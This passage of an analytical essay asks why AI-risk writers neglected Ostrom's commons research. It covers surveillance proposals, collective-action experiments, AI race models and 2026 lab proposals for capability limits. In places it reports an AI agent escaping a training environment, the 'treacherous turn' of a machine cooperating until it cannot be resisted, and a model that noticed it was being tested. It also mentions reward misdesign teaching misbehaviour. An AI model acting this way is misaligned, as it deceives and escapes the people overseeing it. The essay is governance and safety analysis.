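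Such cases were easy to find. In *The miracle of the commons*, the journalist Michelle Nijhuis lists Japanese forest dwellers among the communities Ostrom studied. For Japan, Ostrom relied on fieldwork by the political scientist Margaret McKean, who had not found any commons there that suffered ecological destruction while it was still a commons. Diamond's own book describes societies that saved their forests, including one on the small Pacific island of Tikopia. It also names self-policing by users as one answer to the tragedy of the commons, under conditions much like those Ostrom identified.

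It would be unfair to make much of one note, since Bostrom was looking for exceptions to the claim that no civilisation had destroyed itself, and a forest that survived would not have been one. The note is still slightly revealing, because the book he was using covered both successes and failures, and he needed only the failures for his argument.

### Cameras and neighbours

For policing, Bostrom sketched a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones, and AI checks the recordings as they arrive. If something looks suspicious, the system alerts an officer in a monitoring station, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. He estimated that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of the world's output. He chose the Orwellian name "freedom tag" to remind readers how a government might abuse the system.

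In a note, Bostrom described a less centralized version of the system, which hides the wearer's identity and sends the recording to 100 citizens chosen at random. If at least 10 of them think it needs a closer look, the authorities receive the original. He also suggested requiring the consent of several independent parties before anyone can use the system.

These ideas spread the work of watching, but they leave out most of what made monitoring succeed in Ostrom's cases. Her irrigators had their own water at stake, knew what a normal day at the canal looked like, and learned which neighbours they could trust. The random citizen didn't help write the rule, has no stake in what he sees, and knows little about the context. Because the recording is anonymous, he also can't learn anything about the people he deals with.

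The irrigators' system lets some cheating through, which matters more to Bostrom than to them. The villagers of Yamanaka stole wood for years and their commons survived, but a single homemade nuclear bomb would destroy a city. If the threat came instead from millions of small polluters, as in a worse version of global warming, Bostrom thought that authorities could punish them afterwards and tolerate a few who escaped. He therefore saw little need for constant surveillance against the threat that most resembles Hardin's pasture, though he still wanted a global body to make every state take part.

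### Distrust of central power

These writers probably did not simply prefer central control, since their friend Robin Hanson disagreed with them. In November 2018, he responded to a draft of Bostrom's paper in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on Overcoming Bias. Bostrom had said almost nothing about the drawbacks of stronger governance, on the grounds that people already knew them well. Hanson thought this was lopsided, and that if Bostrom was going to look for unnoticed benefits of governance, he should look for unnoticed dangers too.

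Hanson also doubted that the world was becoming more vulnerable, because he had never seen data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage. He quoted Bostrom's colleague Anders Sandberg, who had plotted the lethality of weapons and found no strong trend in the harm that small actors could do. He warned that "bad cases make bad law" and that existing governments handle extreme scenarios especially badly. Yet he wanted better governance and said he had been working on it for decades. He is best known in this field for proposing that governments use betting markets to choose policies. His reply does not mention fisheries, forests or irrigation systems.

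Alexander also doubted planners. In 2017 he wrote a sympathetic review of *Seeing Like a State*, in which the political scientist James C. Scott describes how officials ruined forests, farms and cities by ignoring what local people knew. His later blog, Astral Codex Ten, published a review of *Order Without Law*, Robert Ellickson's book on how neighbours settle disputes without the courts. One reader responded that societies with informal enforcement can be very kind or very cruel, and pointed out that lynching was also informal enforcement.

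Distrust of the state was not enough to lead these readers to Ostrom, and admiration for markets may not have been either. In *Self-Governance As Co-Production of Rules*, Tarko calls the commons the main counterexample to Adam Smith's invisible hand, the idea that people who pursue their own interests in a market end up serving everyone. A rationalist who admired markets could see that they fail when people share a lake and, like Alexander, turn straight to government.

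In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith noticed that Alexander's pessimism extended to free markets and "spontaneous order". Carlsmith wrote that by the end of the Moloch essay, Alexander had stopped weighing tyranny against chaos and had chosen the singleton, and that he "will risk Stalin, at least substantially". Carlsmith thought Yudkowsky often did the same. Outside *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky had argued that someone would have to use AI to stop everyone else from building a lethal one. According to Carlsmith, rationalists knew about the dangers of control, at least in the abstract and in some blog posts.

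In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) takes Bostrom's premise seriously but looks elsewhere for a remedy. He treats safety as something close to a public good that markets undersupply. He considers a tax on dangerous AI and hopes to reshape markets and other liberal institutions to favour protective technology.

### Where they expected cooperation to fail

Alexander and Bostrom believed that voluntary arrangements are likely to fail on a global scale among powerful rivals when nobody can make those rivals keep their word. Neither they nor Yudkowsky, who mostly criticised formal institutions, held that informal institutions never work. Alexander listed some that do. Bostrom wanted global governance only for problems that could devastate civilisation, and for the near term he recommended modest steps such as background checks in biology laboratories and better protection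 for whistleblowers.

Ostrom's early cases do not refute that. Each lay within one country, and most had courts or officials in the background. Alexander argued that outsiders' armies, diseases or cheaper goods would destroy any well-run community built behind a wall. The village forests that Ostrom described partly support him, since a stronger outsider did wreck the local rules, although it was a government that nationalised the forests to protect the trees.

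People outside the field of AI risk also doubted that Ostrom's approach would work at larger scales. According to an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, the common critique of Ostrom is that her approach may work in small, local commons but is less likely to work beyond them. A writer could hold that view after reading her carefully.

It is harder to argue that these writers rejected Ostrom's evidence as too local. People who reject evidence for that reason usually say so, and apart from "Empirically, no", none of these works discusses self-governing commons long enough to reject them. *Elinor Ostrom, Governing the Commons* criticises political theorists for thinking only in terms of states, and the same habit would explain these writers' silence equally well. Alexander's argument for a gardener for the universe also starts with a thousand fish farms on a lake, and Ostrom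 had studied what people who share a body of water actually do. Doubts about global cooperation are no reason for such an argument to ignore evidence about lakes and forests.

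## Stakes that allow no second try

A writer on AI risk could accept Ostrom's findings about lakes and forests and still have a good reason not to use them. The people she studied developed their rules over years of trial and error, recovering from their mistakes along the way. Humanity cannot recover from an existential catastrophe, so it could not use one to improve its rules. If this argument is right, her findings do not apply to the risks that worried Bostrom and his colleagues most.

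Nobody seems to have made this argument against Ostrom by name, but Bostrom had published most of it by 2002, eleven years before the first version of the race model.

### Mistakes that people survived

The institutions Ostrom studied did develop through trial and error. The fishers of Alanya took years to work out their rota, and West Basin survived years of overpumping while its water producers argued about a remedy.

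Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that people have shaped their attitudes to risk by trial and error, as they lived through many epidemics, wars, earthquakes and industrial accidents, including Chernobyl and the chemical leak at Bhopal. But with an existential risk, he wrote, "there is no opportunity to learn from errors". Waiting for the danger to strike and then limiting the damage is useless, so people have to foresee it and pay for prevention before they have any experience of it.

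He then warned that we "cannot necessarily rely on" the institutions and moral norms that grew out of managing other risks. That is nearly a reason to ignore Ostrom's research, but the word "necessarily" leaves room for some institutions to carry over, and he did not say which ones. In his 2018 research agenda, Dafoe made the related point that society can learn from accidents only if recoverable ones come first.

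The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener turned the contrast into a pair of terms. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, wrote that societies can overcome a tragedy of the commons if they learn through experience to act together. He gave the name "tragedy of the uncommons" to a different problem, in which people misjudge and mismanage rare catastrophic risks. He blamed three things in particular:

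- The unavailability heuristic. People judge a danger by the examples that come to mind, and an event that has never happened supplies none. Slides on the OECD's website add that governments often act on a risk only after a crisis, and a one-time catastrophe may come without one.
- Mass numbing. Concern does not grow in proportion to the number of possible victims.
- Underdeterrence. The threat of a lawsuit or a fine means little if the disaster would also destroy the courts, or cost far more than the culprit could ever pay.

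Wiener concluded that the inability to learn from experience, rather than uncertainty itself, is the best argument for acting early against such risks. He also warned that a careless precaution against one catastrophe could make another more likely. He covered the same ground in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a public lecture at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so researchers in the field had an opportunity to hear it.

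His distinction gives reason to think that Ostrom had answered a different question. The irrigators she studied could see the water level falling. They knew what a shortage was like and didn't need persuading that one could happen.

### Only one globe

Ostrom knew that global problems would be harder. In 1999 she and four co-authors, most of them environmental scientists, reviewed three decades of research in the journal *Science*. Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Commons*, listed six obstacles to applying local lessons to the whole planet:

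- Scale. Larger numbers make it harder to organise, agree on rules and enforce them, and the world then had six billion people.
- Cultural diversity. People with different backgrounds are less likely to find shared interests, and the gap between rich and poor countries makes this worse.
- Linked resources. Climate and biodiversity affect each other in more complicated ways than a forest and the pasture beside it.
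- Faster change. Learning by doing becomes more difficult because "past lessons are less and less applicable to current problems".
- Unanimity. A treaty binds only the governments that accept it, so each can hold out for special privileges.
- A single planet. People who ruined a local resource could once move to another, but "at the global level there is no place to move".

The last of these is the same point about errors that Bostrom made in his paper three years later. The six obstacles do not apply equally to AI. A race between a handful of developers does not have the problem of too many participants, but the warnings about fast change and the lack of a second planet fit it well.

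Ostrom and colleagues said these obstacles meant that no one could build on past successes as confidently. They still thought the local cases offered starting points, such as institutions at several levels and better shared data. They wrote that the communication and trust needed would be "broad and deep beyond precedent, but not beyond possibility".

The one-shot argument has force where groups cannot try different rules side by side. Ostrom and colleagues illustrated the value of such trials by comparing grasslands in northern China, Mongolia and southern Siberia. Russia and China had both imposed state collectives, and China had later divided the pasture among households, while Mongolia had let herders keep their traditional group property and seasonal movements. About three-quarters of the Russian pasture was degraded, compared with more than a third of the Chinese and a tenth of the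 Mongolian. The comparison was possible only because the three countries had not all followed one policy. Ostrom and colleagues argued that when many groups try different rules, any one of them may still fail, but a disaster that ruins every resource in the region becomes much less likely.

Villages that choose their own fishing rules are far less likely to lose all their fisheries than villages that share a single rule, provided their failures are independent. Suppose ten villages each choose their own rules, and each has a 10 per cent chance of ruining its own fishery. The chance of losing all ten fisheries is then one in ten billion. If all ten villages followed a single rule with the same 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of losing them all would be one in ten.

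Now suppose that any village that fails also destroys the other nine. The chance that at least one of ten independent experiments fails is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, while the single rule still carries a 10 per cent risk, so variety is now the more dangerous policy. On these numbers, anyone who thinks that one badly built AI could end civilisation has a real reason to doubt that ten developers should each find their own way. The same reasoning supports Bostrom's wish for strong global governance, at least if a world authority is no more likely to make a mistake than a single village.

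### The case for not waiting

Ostrom wrote about global problems several more times. In a magazine article, Ostrom (2008) repeated that effective governance had proved harder to establish globally than locally. Her background paper on climate change for the World Bank appeared the following year, in the month she won the Nobel prize.

Ostrom (2009), in *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*, called climate change potentially the largest collective action problem the world had ever knowingly faced. She agreed that no country could solve it alone. But governments had failed for decades to reach an enforceable agreement, and if everyone kept waiting for one, it might come too late to prevent disaster. A treaty would also depend on people changing how they travelled and how they built and heated their homes, and they would evade rules they did not trust.

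She therefore wanted action at every level at once. Much of it would pay for itself locally. American families could cut their emissions and energy use by around 30 per cent, and save money in the long run, with better insulation and more efficient cars. Berkeley, California, offered to cover the initial cost of solar panels and similar improvements and recover it through property taxes over 20 years. Property owners applied for the pilot's entire $1.5 million within ten minutes. Ten American states had agreed to reduce carbon dioxide from power stations by 10 per cent by 2018, and the European Union had a market in emission permits for about 10,000 industrial plants.

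Ostrom acknowledged that this approach has a weakness, which economists call leakage. If Europe makes emissions expensive, a chemical company can move its plant to a country that does not. She expected people to cooperate when many of them accept shared responsibility, they receive reliable and frequent information, they know who else has agreed and that someone is checking, and at least some of them can talk to each other.

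Her paper answers the complaint that she had nothing to say about the planet as a whole, but it is less helpful on catastrophes that one actor can cause. Emissions add up, so every tonne that Berkeley avoids does some good even if another city does nothing. If nine AI developers are careful and the tenth builds a system that kills everyone, the care of the nine has achieved nothing. Leakage is also more serious with AI, because the laxest country could host the project that causes the catastrophe. Still, she was surely right that waiting does harm. A world authority created after the dangerous technology arrives would also be too late to prevent a catastrophe.

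### Games with a single disaster

Economists and biologists have tested in the laboratory whether people cooperate when one failure costs them nearly everything. The biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues introduced the standard game in 2008. They gave each member of a six-person group €40. In each of ten rounds, players could contribute €0, €2 or €4 towards preventing a simulated climate disaster, and they saw what the others had paid but could not talk. If the group had collected €120 by the end, the players kept the money they had left. If not, each player risked losing all of it.

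A player who paid a fair share of €20 had €20 left for certain. A player who paid nothing and let the group fail would keep, on average, €4 when the chance of loss was 90 per cent, the same €20 when it was 50 per cent, and €36 when it was 10 per cent. At 90 per cent, five of the ten groups reached the target and the other five only just missed it. One group in ten succeeded at 50 per cent, and none did at 10 per cent.

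Half the groups cooperated without discussion or a second try when they believed the danger was great. Anna Dreber, who co-wrote a commentary on the experiment, told the news agency IPS that the groups that failed could learn to do better if they played again. That is encouraging for the study of cooperation, but people could not try again after an existential catastrophe.

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to pay. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when people do not know where the danger begins. They divided 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid 5 cents to everyone in the group. In the basic version, if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15 of their earnings.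 Players first proposed a group target and pledged an amount of their own, neither of which was binding, and then decided only once how many chips to buy.

In the other versions, after everyone had chosen, a spinning wheel determined the size of the loss (€10 to €20), the number of chips needed (100 to 200), or both.

| What was uncertain | Chips pledged per group | Chips bought per group | Groups that avoided the loss |
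|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| The size of the loss | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The number of chips needed | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Players still cooperated when they were unsure how bad the disaster would be, but cooperation collapsed when they were unsure how much prevention was enough. Their incentives explain why. When the target is 150 and the other nine have bought 135 chips, the last player can save himself €15 by paying €6 for the remaining 15. In this situation, which game theorists call a coordination game, a player wants to cooperate if he expects the others to.

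When the target could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip above 100 lowers the risk by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each player. The chip also pays each player 5 cents. An expensive chip brings the group €2 but gives its buyer only 20 cents and costs the buyer €1, so each player does better to leave the purchase to someone else, as in the prisoner's dilemma. According to *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, the same logic applies to countries, and a large emitter such as China or the United States would want to cut its emissions if it were confident that enough others would do so and that together they would stay below a known threshold.

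AI developers are in the worse position because nobody knows how much testing is enough, or how capable a system must be before a mistake with it becomes fatal. People who accept the one-shot argument can therefore cite this experiment. But the disaster's finality cannot be what made cooperation collapse, because the disaster was equally final in all four versions.

Two groups with a known target still failed to reach 150, and in each of them a single player had given much less than he pledged. Players who knew the target were usually trustworthy, but a group had no protection against one who was not, because the others could not see a broken pledge until it was too late and could not penalise it.

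Barrett and Dannenberg recommended changing incentives instead of relying on fear. The Montreal Protocol did this by restricting trade with countries that stayed outside it, and an agreement on oil tankers did it with a technical standard that became more attractive as more countries adopted it. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, a player saves 80 cents by withholding an expensive chip, so a penalty slightly above that would make the player contribute it. Ostrom's herders solved their problem the same way, by hiring an enforcer.

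### Warnings that arrive in time

Uncertainty can also shrink as the danger gets closer. In a later experiment, the same two researchers kept the average target at 150 chips but narrowed the range around it. Still no group avoided the loss when the range was 140 to 160, but four groups in ten did when it was 145 to 155.

Hurlstone, White and Newell describe that result in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), but they thought a single decision was too unlike real negotiations. They returned to Milinski's ten rounds, with 240 people in groups of six and $40 for each person. Players made proposals and pledges before rounds 1 and 6, and a group that missed its target lost 90 per cent of its remaining money. Some groups knew that the target was $120, while others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of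 the groups that knew only the range received an unexpected warning that narrowed it to either $84–156 or $108–132.

Groups that knew the target paid $119 on average, and those that didn't paid $101. The vague warning raised the $101 average only to $109, a difference that could easily be chance, but the precise warning raised it to $124. Seven of the ten groups with a precise warning paid at least $120, compared with three of the ten without a warning, though there were too few groups to rule out chance. Only two of those seven reached $132, the amount that guaranteed safety, which came to $22 per member.

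Even the uninformed groups paid close to $107 in total, the best amount for the group as a whole, although theory predicted that selfish players would pay about $11. This experiment is not directly comparable with the one-decision game, because its range was wider and full safety would have cost the players everything they had. Seeing one another pay each round may have kept people from giving up.

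Hurlstone and colleagues also describe two experiments in which pledges or an intermediate target partway through the game helped groups with a known target. In one, the computer forced three poor players to pay the maximum for three rounds while three rich ones paid nothing. Once everyone could choose, the rich kept paying less unless the players could make pledges. With pledges, the rich signalled that they would make up the difference, the poor believed them, and many more groups succeeded. In the other, groups had to reach an intermediate target by the middle of the game, which modestly improved their chances of reaching the final one.

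### What can recur before a disaster

In these games, the disaster can happen only once, but the players deal with one another ten times before it. The one-shot argument does not distinguish the single disaster from the repeated dealings that precede it. AI developers release systems, run safety tests, report incidents and admit inspectors many times before anyone builds a system that could end civilisation. An agreement on testing could fail at one release and work better at the next.

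Countries cannot learn to prevent nuclear war by trial and error. But under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors visited each other's sites for 13 years. They could improve their procedures and check whether the other side was keeping its word without any missile being fired.

Failure would have been final in more of Ostrom's own cases than this argument implies. If seawater had filled West Basin, the water producers would have had no second basin. They learned from salty wells, a survey, failed talks and a lawsuit while the basin was still usable, and improved their rules for pumping, measuring and paying. Ostrom's findings about such rules concern the years before a disaster, so they are relevant even when the disaster would be final.

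Some of Ostrom's principles apply to AI risk better than others. Monitoring by the parties themselves and quick ways to settle disputes are useful wherever people deal with one another repeatedly. Graduated sanctions would suit a company that files a safety report late, but they would be useless against one that has just released a fatal system, because a light first fine only makes sense if there can be a second offence.

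The variety that looked dangerous with ten villages is also less alarming when countries experiment with inspection. Ten countries can try ten ways of checking safety tests, and one method's failure does not destroy the other nine countries unless it lets a fatal system through. The countries should stop experimenting when they reach systems that could be fatal, so they need to recognise such systems in advance.

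A defender of the one-shot argument can reasonably reply that small failures may not resemble the large one. Ostrom and colleagues described the climate as largely self-healing until human actions pass some threshold, and a system like that gives little sign of trouble while people are learning to manage it. They also warned that past lessons become less useful as change speeds up. AI might be worse. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which a machine cooperates while it is weak because that is the best way to become strong, and stops once nobody can resist it. People would find every test before that point reassuring and draw the wrong lessons from it. The experiment with warnings strengthens this reply, because vague information hardly changed what people did, and a minor AI incident is a vague warning at best.

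Ostrom's evidence cannot show how often warnings come in time. Any commons that has lasted for centuries survived its early mistakes, and groups that quickly made a fatal one left little for an anthropologist to study. Ostrom herself said that her cases were not a random sample, and concluding from them that trial and error is safe would mean relying mostly on groups that survived.

But the reply concerns what people can learn about the technology more than what they can learn about one another. Even if an incident teaches them nothing about how a superintelligent machine would fail, they can still learn which company reported it promptly, which concealed it, and whether the inspectors noticed. Rivals need that knowledge to decide whose promises to trust, whatever the danger turns out to be. It may also mislead them, because a company that has been honest about ten minor releases could still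 cheat on the eleventh if it expects that one to put it permanently beyond its rivals' reach. The West Basin producers had no such final round because they expected to be neighbours for decades.

### Whether it explains the silence

If the one-shot argument explains why early writers on AI risk rarely used Ostrom's research, they should have preferred research on dangers that nobody can rehearse, and to some extent they did. The argument would explain their fondness for Schelling, who wrote about nuclear war, better than a taste for mathematics would. Dafoe's precedents from nuclear arms control also fit this explanation.

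Early writers on AI risk did not consistently apply the argument that the stakes allow no second try. Askell and colleagues took lessons from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the nuclear industry founded after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and from Responsible Care, a programme that American chemical companies adopted after Bhopal. Bostrom had named Bhopal as the kind of disaster that people learn from by trial and error. He also counted the Montreal Protocol as a success, although governments tightened it repeatedly as they learned more. Writers who were willing to learn from these cases could also have learned from Ostrom's research on irrigators.

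## Whether an AI race is a commons

Irrigators share water, but it is less obvious what competing AI developers share. If they share nothing that can run out, Ostrom studied a different kind of problem, and writers on AI risk had a defensible reason for rarely using her research.

A common-pool resource can be used up, and it is hard to keep people from using it. Whether an AI race involves one depends on which part of the race a writer treats as the resource.

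### What a race uses up

One candidate for the shared resource is the prize. In the race model only one team wins it, so nothing is left for the others. Adding teams lowers each team's chance of winning but leaves the prize the same size, whereas adding boats shrinks a fishery. The winner may also be able to keep everyone else out afterwards, which nobody can easily do with a fishery. A prize like that is a private good, and the race is a contest for it.

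Safety is a public good. If every leading developer takes care, everyone on Earth is safer, including people who have never heard of these companies, and one person's safety doesn't reduce anyone else's. Dafoe's phrase "global public bads" reflects roughly this view. A reader who starts with this view will look to work on treaties and arms control before work on shared resources such as fisheries.

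De Neufville and Baum (2021), in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, sorted such problems in more detail, by whether anyone can exclude others from a good, whether one person's use diminishes another's, and whether the result depends on a single actor or several. Clean air depends on what all the polluters do, so one careless factory does limited harm. Protection from a fatal AI may depend entirely on the least careful developer able to build one, which economists call a weakest-link problem.

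In the 2013 race model, only the winner's precautions matter, because only the winner finishes an AI. If five teams all choose a safety level of 0.9, the risk of disaster is 10 per cent. An AI race comes closest to a commons if all five teams finish and any of their systems could cause the disaster. The chance that none does is then 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so the risk rises to 41 per cent. Each careless developer adds to a risk that all of them share, much as each of Hardin's polluters adds waste to the same river.

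Even so, an AI race lacks a shared limit like that of a groundwater basin. Engineers can estimate a basin's safe yield, and nobody else can pump the acre-foot that Pasadena has already taken. No one has decided how much risk of catastrophe AI developers may create together. If governments set a ceiling of, say, 1 per cent a year, a company that used half of it would leave only half for its rivals. That allowance would be a common-pool resource as long as newcomers were hard to keep out, but it would exist only because governments had set the ceiling.

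Competition can also produce safety as a by-product. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He wrote that after a few recruits do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mancur Olson had argued that large groups often get public goods this way, as a side effect of something members want for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked this effect but objected that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, and so encourages others to do the same.

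An AI race is therefore a contest for a private prize in which the contestants also determine how much safety everyone else gets. It doesn't meet the definition of a common-pool resource, but Ostrom's research covered similar problems. The irrigators she studied had to clean their canals as well as share the water, and a clean canal also served farmers who had skipped the work. Catching cheats also benefited farmers who had not helped catch them. Both are problems of providing a public good, and the irrigators had found ways to solve them.

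### Why a runner-up might not sign

*Superintelligence 28* likened an AI race to a tragedy of the commons, except that the race has a winner-takes-all prize. How much this difference matters for an agreement depends on how hostile the rivals are.

Take the race model with the teams' capabilities public and the leader 0.3 ahead of the runner-up. The leader's safety level works out at 0.3/e, where e is the runner-up's enmity. That is 0.3 when the runner-up is fully hostile (e = 1) and 0.6 when it is half as hostile. The runner-up can then expect these payoffs, with its own success worth 1 and the leader's worth 1 − e:

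| Runner-up's enmity | From the race | If both keep to complete safety | If it breaks the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1 | 0 | 0 | almost 0.7 |
| e = 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | almost 0.7 |

Ostrom's herders each gain 10 by agreeing and could gain only 1 more by cheating. The fully hostile runner-up values a safe victory for its rival no more than a disaster, so it gains nothing by signing, and it could gain a lot by cheating. The less hostile one gains 0.2 by signing and could gain almost another 0.2 by cheating, so it has a reason to sign if someone can detect and punish cheating.

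A single prize therefore doesn't rule out a contract. Agreement becomes difficult when a team also knows it is behind and finds the leader's victory unacceptable. Giving the loser part of the winnings would help, as the windfall paper proposed. The Raymond Basin agreement similarly let every producer keep about three-quarters of its water.

Companies competing for customers are rarely so hostile, but governments may be. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech, described two stories that guide American policy on AI. In one, AI may escape human control, so the world must act together to slow it down. In the other, China is an adversary that the United States must beat. Many of the people involved believe both stories, although a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation.

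The Internet Governance Project doubts that nations are in an AI race, since Chinese and American firms depend on the same supply chains and users choose from both. If it is right, several developers can prosper at once, and the idea of a single prize is a forecast about superintelligence that describes today's industry poorly.

By Ostrom's own standards, the most serious difference is how much harm the users can do to outsiders. In her cases they could do little, but the developers of a dangerous AI could harm eight billion people who have no vote on how much testing is enough. Even if the developers kept their agreement, they might have agreed on a level of risk that suits only them. The herders' contract doesn't address this problem, because everyone who depended on the meadow was a party to it.

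### A few rivals with a common fear

In other ways, AI developers are better placed than Ostrom's irrigators. Her cases had at least 50 users, while only a handful of companies lead AI, and each knows who the others are. Developers also have more reason to be careful than Hardin's herdsman, who bears only a fraction of the damage he does. As *Superintelligence 28* also points out, a team that wins the race but destroys the world gains nothing.

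The leading companies have already given up some speed. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a training environment. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. In late November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

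Earlier that year, 1,324 employees of AI companies had signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Internet Governance Project criticized the letter but agreed that competition discourages companies from slowing down. The water producers of West Basin had faced the same difficulty.

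### The same objection applies to Hardin

Anyone who leaves Ostrom out because an AI race is not a commons has to leave Hardin out too. The herdsmen in Hardin's pasture are not competing to win it. Each sells his own animals, none wants his neighbours to fail, and the people who lose the grass are the ones who overgrazed it. Hardin's remarks on pollution fit AI a little better, since polluters also harm people who had no part in the decision, but polluters are not racing each other for a prize.

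A defender could reply that writers needed Hardin only for the shape of the incentives, in which one party gains and everyone shares the loss. This is partly right, because payoffs alone can show that people are in a trap. But their escape depends on details such as whether they can talk, watch one another and punish a breach, so a remedy that worked in one trap may fail in another with the same payoffs. A writer could therefore, without contradiction, accept Hardin's diagnosis for AI and doubt that Ostrom's remedies would work there.

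But a writer who argues this cannot borrow Hardin's remedies either. The incentives also differ somewhat. A herder does best to overgraze whatever the others do, but a team in the race model usually does best to keep some of its precautions. Every extra animal wears down the pasture, while the losing teams' carelessness does harm only by pushing the winner to be careless too.

The inconsistency applies to few of the early writers, since only the 2016 version of the race model cites Hardin. There is also little evidence that they passed over Ostrom because she had studied the wrong kind of problem. In the sample, only the 2015 note compares an AI race with a commons, and its writer saw the mismatch but still recommended Ostrom's research.

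De Neufville and Baum found in 2021 that writing on AI and collective action generally had little grounding in the broader social science. A writer who rejected Ostrom's research because an AI race wasn't a commons would be expected to cite research on the type of problem it was, such as a public goods problem or a contest, but most works in the sample cite very little of it. De Neufville and Baum listed self-organising by communities, which was Ostrom's subject, as one of three main types of solution, alongside government regulation and private markets. They thought that AI would need a mix of all three.

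### Limits on capability

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to discuss publicly the sort of agreement that the 2013 race report had presented only as a hope. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of his company's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. He suggested that labs adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that no lab cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

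Altman and Brockman took up the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted evolving limits on how far superintelligence surpasses people, and proof of sufficient safeguards before a lab passes each limit. Downes (2026), in a comment on the post under the same title, called it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures in return and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

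Loss misses whatever a model gains in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve problems and write code. Kaplan used OpenAI's own models as evidence. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reported the figures, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
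|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated from models with downloadable weights that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. He was unsure whether this would hold for the leading closed models.

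Kaplan's second objection was that labs could game the measure. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that he described several ways to make a model's loss look worse without weakening the finished product, such as changing how training winds down. Customers do not pay for low loss, so this would do the lab almost no harm.

He also feared that a cap would push labs towards smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning, in which one badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. In Anthropic's audits of four recent models, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan called this result preliminary, partly because the largest model showed the most awareness that it was being tested.

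The comparison with Ostrom's design principles that follows is the author's own.

The boundaries are unclear. Altman and Brockman addressed every frontier lab but did not say where the first limit should be. Laws in California and New York define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, yet Anthropic disclosed on the day of Kaplan's post that most of its 2026 models had used fewer. The labs also lack a common unit because each measures loss on its own data, whereas the Los Angeles water producers could all measure in acre-feet.

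A ceiling on capability also differs from a limit on pumping. The producers had to divide a fixed amount of water, but a lab that reaches the ceiling leaves just as much room for the others, so the labs have no shares to argue over. However, proportional cuts kept the producers in the same order, while a common ceiling lets the labs that are behind catch up. The leader therefore gives up the most and has the strongest reason to refuse. In the race model, when capabilities are public, the leader's level of safety also depends on the size of its lead. If the agreement collapsed while the labs were level, the race that followed could therefore be more dangerous than the one they had stopped.

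Altman and Brockman did not say who would check compliance. Kaplan proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with much the same access as its staff, and 凤凰网 reported that both companies had committed to having them. These evaluators would be more like the Los Angeles watermaster than the farmer waiting for his turn at the canal. Kaplan also wanted to track how capable finished models were. A lab could lower its measured capability only by making its product worse or by lying, and auditors could more easily catch the lie. The fishers of Alanya had used the same principle when they chose a rota that made cheating nearly pointless.

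Monitoring labs by their published loss also gives information to their competitors, a problem the fishers did not face. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki admitting that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. In reply, Kaplan revealed that an unreleased Anthropic model had scored 186.3, compared with 179.4 for the company's best public model. Knowing where rivals stand can lead teams in the race model to take more risk, so evaluators would do better to report only whether a lab had stayed within the limit.

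Altman and Brockman proposed no sanctions for a lab that broke the rules. Amodei has asked for legislation that would include testing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. A court would then be able to enforce the agreement, as in West Basin.

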